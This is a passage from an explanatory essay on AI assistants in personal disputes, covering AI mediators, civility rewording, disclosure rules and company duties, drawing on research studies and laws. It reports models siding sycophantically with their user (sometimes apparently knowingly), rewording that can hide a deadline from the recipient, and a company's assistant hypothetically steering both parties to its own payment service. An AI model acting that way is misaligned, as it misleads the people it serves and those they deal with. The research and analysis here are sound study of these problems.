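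In bargaining over a single price, Erdogan and colleagues scored each result by how evenly it divided the gain. If the buyer would pay up to *v*, the seller would accept as little as *c*, and they agree on a price *p*, the score is

4(*v* − *p*)(*p* − *c*)/(*v* − *c*)².

An even split scores 1 and a failure to agree scores 0. In the rent example, $2,000 would score 1 and $2,080 would score 0.36. Grok 4.7 averaged 0.71 when the agents knew only whether a profitable deal existed, and 0.17 when they knew each other's limits. GPT-6 Sol improved from 0.71 to 0.83. A cautious mediator could therefore tell the landlord and tenant that their limits overlap without revealing either figure. Erdogan and colleagues tested only AI agents, so people might not respond the same way.

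People also have reasons to mislead a mediator. Suppose it sets the rent halfway between the limits the landlord and tenant report. If both are honest, the rent is $2,000. If the landlord claims she can't take less than $1,980, the rent becomes $2,040, and she gains $40 a month. If the tenant exaggerates too, the talks can fail, as they can when both parties mislead their own assistants. A later essay on Tessler and colleagues' system, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, warns that adding up the strength of people's preferences may reward exaggeration. Using only rankings limits this problem, but it also discards the fact that the lease matters three times as much to the landlord as to the tenant.

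A party with the better assistant or the better alternatives gives up an advantage by accepting a neutral mediator. Others may object to the mediator being an AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) found that people were less willing to join a discussion run with AI than one run by humans, especially if they were sceptical about AI's role in society. Most of these people had probably never joined a discussion run with AI, so trying one might change their minds.

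A party is sometimes right to refuse a compromise. If the law entitles the tenant to working heating, for example, a deal in which the landlord repairs half the radiators is worse than a complaint to the housing authority. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), one critic of Tessler and colleagues' system makes a related argument about politics, that a system designed to maximise consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation.

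### Rewording messages to be more civil

Rewording requires less trust than mediation because each person keeps their own assistant and decides what to send. It is meant to stop escalation by changing a message before it can offend the other person.

In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) paired 1,574 Americans who disagreed about gun laws. In half the pairs, one person got suggestions from GPT-3 before sending some of their messages. The suggestions restated the partner's point, acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, or made the message more polite. People accepted two-thirds of them.

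The unassisted partners benefited most. When the assistant offered at least one rewording, they rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in chats without AI did. They were also 2.5 points more willing to respect and listen to political opponents in general, and this difference grew to about 6 points after four offers. The assisted people didn't rate the conversation any higher, but their respect for opponents rose by a similar amount. Neither side changed its views on guns more than people in the chats without AI did.

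This is good evidence that one party's assistant can help the other. But when the researchers contacted participants again nearly three months later, they found no remaining effect. Only 44 percent of participants were in chats that ran to the planned length, so the larger figure is based on people who kept talking. The experiment also had no pairs in which both people got suggestions.

Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025) tested that situation in groups in *AI-Mediated Communication Reshapes Social Structure in Opinion-Diverse Groups*. They put 557 people into 60 online sessions on political topics, and either everyone in a session got suggestions from GPT-4o or nobody did. In some sessions, the model helped people express their own view. In others, its "relational" suggestions also took account of the rest of the group's views. After each three-minute discussion, people could move to a different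 group.

People who received relational suggestions ended up in more politically mixed groups than people without AI, but those who received self-focused suggestions did not, and the groups grew further apart in their views. The same model wrote both kinds of suggestions, so the difference came from its instructions. People sent 96 percent of the suggestions they used unedited, which makes the company's default instructions especially important.

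Claggett, Kraut and Shirado (2025), in *Relational AI*, found a similar contrast in behaviour. In their experiment, 482 people chatted with a partner who shared or opposed their views, then played a game that measured trust. Suggestions matched to the user's own views and style widened the gap between how people treated allies and opponents. Relational suggestions raised cooperation with opponents to the level seen with allies. The experiment compared kinds of help, so it doesn't add to Argyle and colleagues' evidence about partners who have no help.

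Making a message more polite can hide information that the other person needs. Argyle and colleagues checked that rewording didn't change what the messages were about, but a message can become less forceful without changing topic. Suppose the tenant writes, "Fix the heating by Friday or I'm moving out." A rewording that thanks the landlord for her patience and says the heating remains a concern is still about the heating, but she may not realise that she has until Friday.

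In Huq and colleagues' sessions, people who relied more on the AI also sent more messages. If only one person in a quarrel has an AI assistant, the other may receive considerate messages faster than they can answer them.

### Hiding which side is the user's

Rewording changes what the other person reads, but not each user's own view of the quarrel. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tried to make the advice itself less partial. They wrote 60 disputes, over things like an overhanging tree, an inheritance or washing up, with an account from each side. The model always saw both accounts. They varied only which account the user called "my side" and which came first, making 240 versions. Unlike the retold Reddit stories in *ELEPHANT*, versions of the same dispute couldn't differ in their facts.

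Christian and Mazor tested two models, GPT-4.1 and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, and both favoured the user. They measured this in log-odds, where each additional point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. GPT-4.1's log-odds of siding with a position were on average 9.3 points higher when the position belonged to the user, which multiplies the odds by about 11,000. A position with odds of 1 to 100 when it belonged to the other person would have odds of more than 100 to 1 when it belonged to the user. The model had to answer with one word, and a longer answer might have been more balanced.

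Asking for impartiality didn't remove the bias. When the user told GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic, it became biased against the user by about 6 points. Other instructions only reduced the bias.

The researchers then gave each model the answer of a "blinded" copy of itself, which had read about Person D and Person Q and couldn't tell which was the user. This reduced bias much more than any instruction did, but didn't eliminate it. GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's answer 83 percent of the time when it favoured the user and 76 percent when it didn't. Christian and Mazor take this as a sign that the models sometimes favour users knowingly. A simpler possibility is that the model treats the copy's answer as one more piece of evidence and weighs it with bias. A company could avoid the problem by showing users the copy's answer directly.

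The method takes extra computing time, and the models rarely used it well without help. It also needs both accounts, because blinding can't restore facts that a user leaves out. If Nora and Kate each gave both accounts to a blinded copy of the same model, they should usually get the same verdict, but they would then in effect be sharing a mediator.

Specific instructions can still change how an assistant talks. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) built an AI that prepared students, one at a time, for a negotiation with two fictional roommates. At first, 36.6 percent of its messages affirmed the student, about twice the rate for professional mediators. Afterward, students who had used it rated the disputed issues as slightly more important, while those who had talked to a human mediator rated them as less important.

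Bergen and Kraus then instructed the AI to challenge vague answers and ask, "What if your roommate sees this completely differently?" They also made a second AI check its messages more strictly. The rate of affirmation fell to 16.8 percent. Students' trust in the mediator no longer rose significantly, but only 22 students tried the new version, so this may be due to chance. None of the students negotiated afterward, so the experiment can't show whether the change would have helped them reach a deal.

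Christian and Mazor didn't test whether people would choose a blinded assistant. The best evidence comes from an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which 55 percent of people preferred the sycophantic AI. Those who picked the challenging AI tended to value its objectivity. If two people in a quarrel chose independently at that rate, both would have the sycophantic AI in about 30 percent of pairs. In the other 70 percent, at least one person would have the challenging AI, which might be enough to produce an apology. The 30 percent figure could be higher in practice, because friends and relatives may have similar tastes and people may want more support after a quarrel than they did in this experiment.

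*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) points out that an assistant can be supportive while offering criticism. A user can also get an impartial judgement and still have an assistant take their side in a negotiation. For example, a tenant could ask a blinded copy whether his complaint is fair, then have his own assistant argue for it.

### Telling the other person

If people had to disclose AI help, those who write well without it would be less likely to be wrongly suspected of using it. But people already penalize partners they suspect of using AI, and disclosure can trigger the same penalty.

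PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) describes experiments in which more than 3,000 people played five kinds of two-player game for money. An algorithm sometimes made choices that affected the other player's earnings. It reports that trust suffered when people knew that AI was involved. An algorithm that decides how to split money is closer to a delegate than to an assistant that edits a paragraph, so disclosing light editing may harm trust less.

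If disclosure is voluntary, a tenant who admits to using an assistant may face the penalty while a landlord who hides hers avoids it. Each might agree to disclose if the other had to. A messaging app could arrange this by revealing AI use only when both people have turned on disclosure, but it wouldn't detect text pasted from elsewhere.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does little to solve this problem. Under Article 50, companies must design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting directly with one, unless it's obvious. Companies must also mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect, except where the tool only helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially change the user's input. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and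 someone takes editorial responsibility. This disclosure duty doesn't apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional activity.

A tenant who sends his landlord an AI-drafted letter has no duty under Article 50 to tell her that AI drafted it. A property company that sends him one doesn't either, because a private letter isn't published to inform the public. A hidden mark may not survive when someone copies the text into a message, and the reader would need software to find it. The rule about direct interaction could apply to a private conversation if an assistant replies by itself. It is less clear whether the rule applies when the assistant writes in the tenant's name with his permission, since the assistant's provider could argue that the landlord is interacting with the tenant.

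### Duties on the companies

Some proposals regulate the company instead of the message. The legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have argued for a duty of loyalty, which would forbid companies from using personal data or designing products in ways that conflict with the interests of people who trust them. This duty could stop a company from using its assistant to steer both the landlord and the tenant to its own $30 payment service. It would cover private conversations because it arises from the relationship between the company and its user, whoever the user is writing to.

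But a duty of loyalty to the user doesn't protect anyone else. It wouldn't help the flatmate who pays for a parking space he can't use. It could make a quarrel worse if courts decided that a loyal assistant must pursue every advantage its user asks for, as lawyers sometimes must. A workable duty would have to let an assistant tell its own user when they were wrong and refuse to deceive the other party.

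Another rule would require a company to disclose that it was assisting both sides, as most American states require of a real estate agent who represents both buyer and seller. An agent knows who the clients are, but an AI company would have to work out that two of its users were talking to each other, perhaps by comparing their private chats. Telling the landlord would also reveal that the tenant had an assistant. A general notice that the other person might use the same product would avoid both problems, but it would tell the landlord little. A ban on using one person's chats to advise the other would protect users better without requiring any notice.

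Existing laws on shared pricing algorithms target a different relationship. New York restricts landlords' use of software that combines data from several property owners to recommend rents. A California law in force since January 2026 covers pricing algorithms in any industry that are used by two or more businesses and draw on competitors' data. It forbids using such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing another business into adopting its recommended price.

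A landlord and a tenant aren't competitors, so these laws don't regulate what their assistants say to each other. They could apply to the landlord's opening figure of $2,200 if it came from a service that combines data from competing landlords. They are less likely to apply if she and her neighbour each ask the same general chatbot what to charge and get the same answer, without agreeing on anything or sharing their data.
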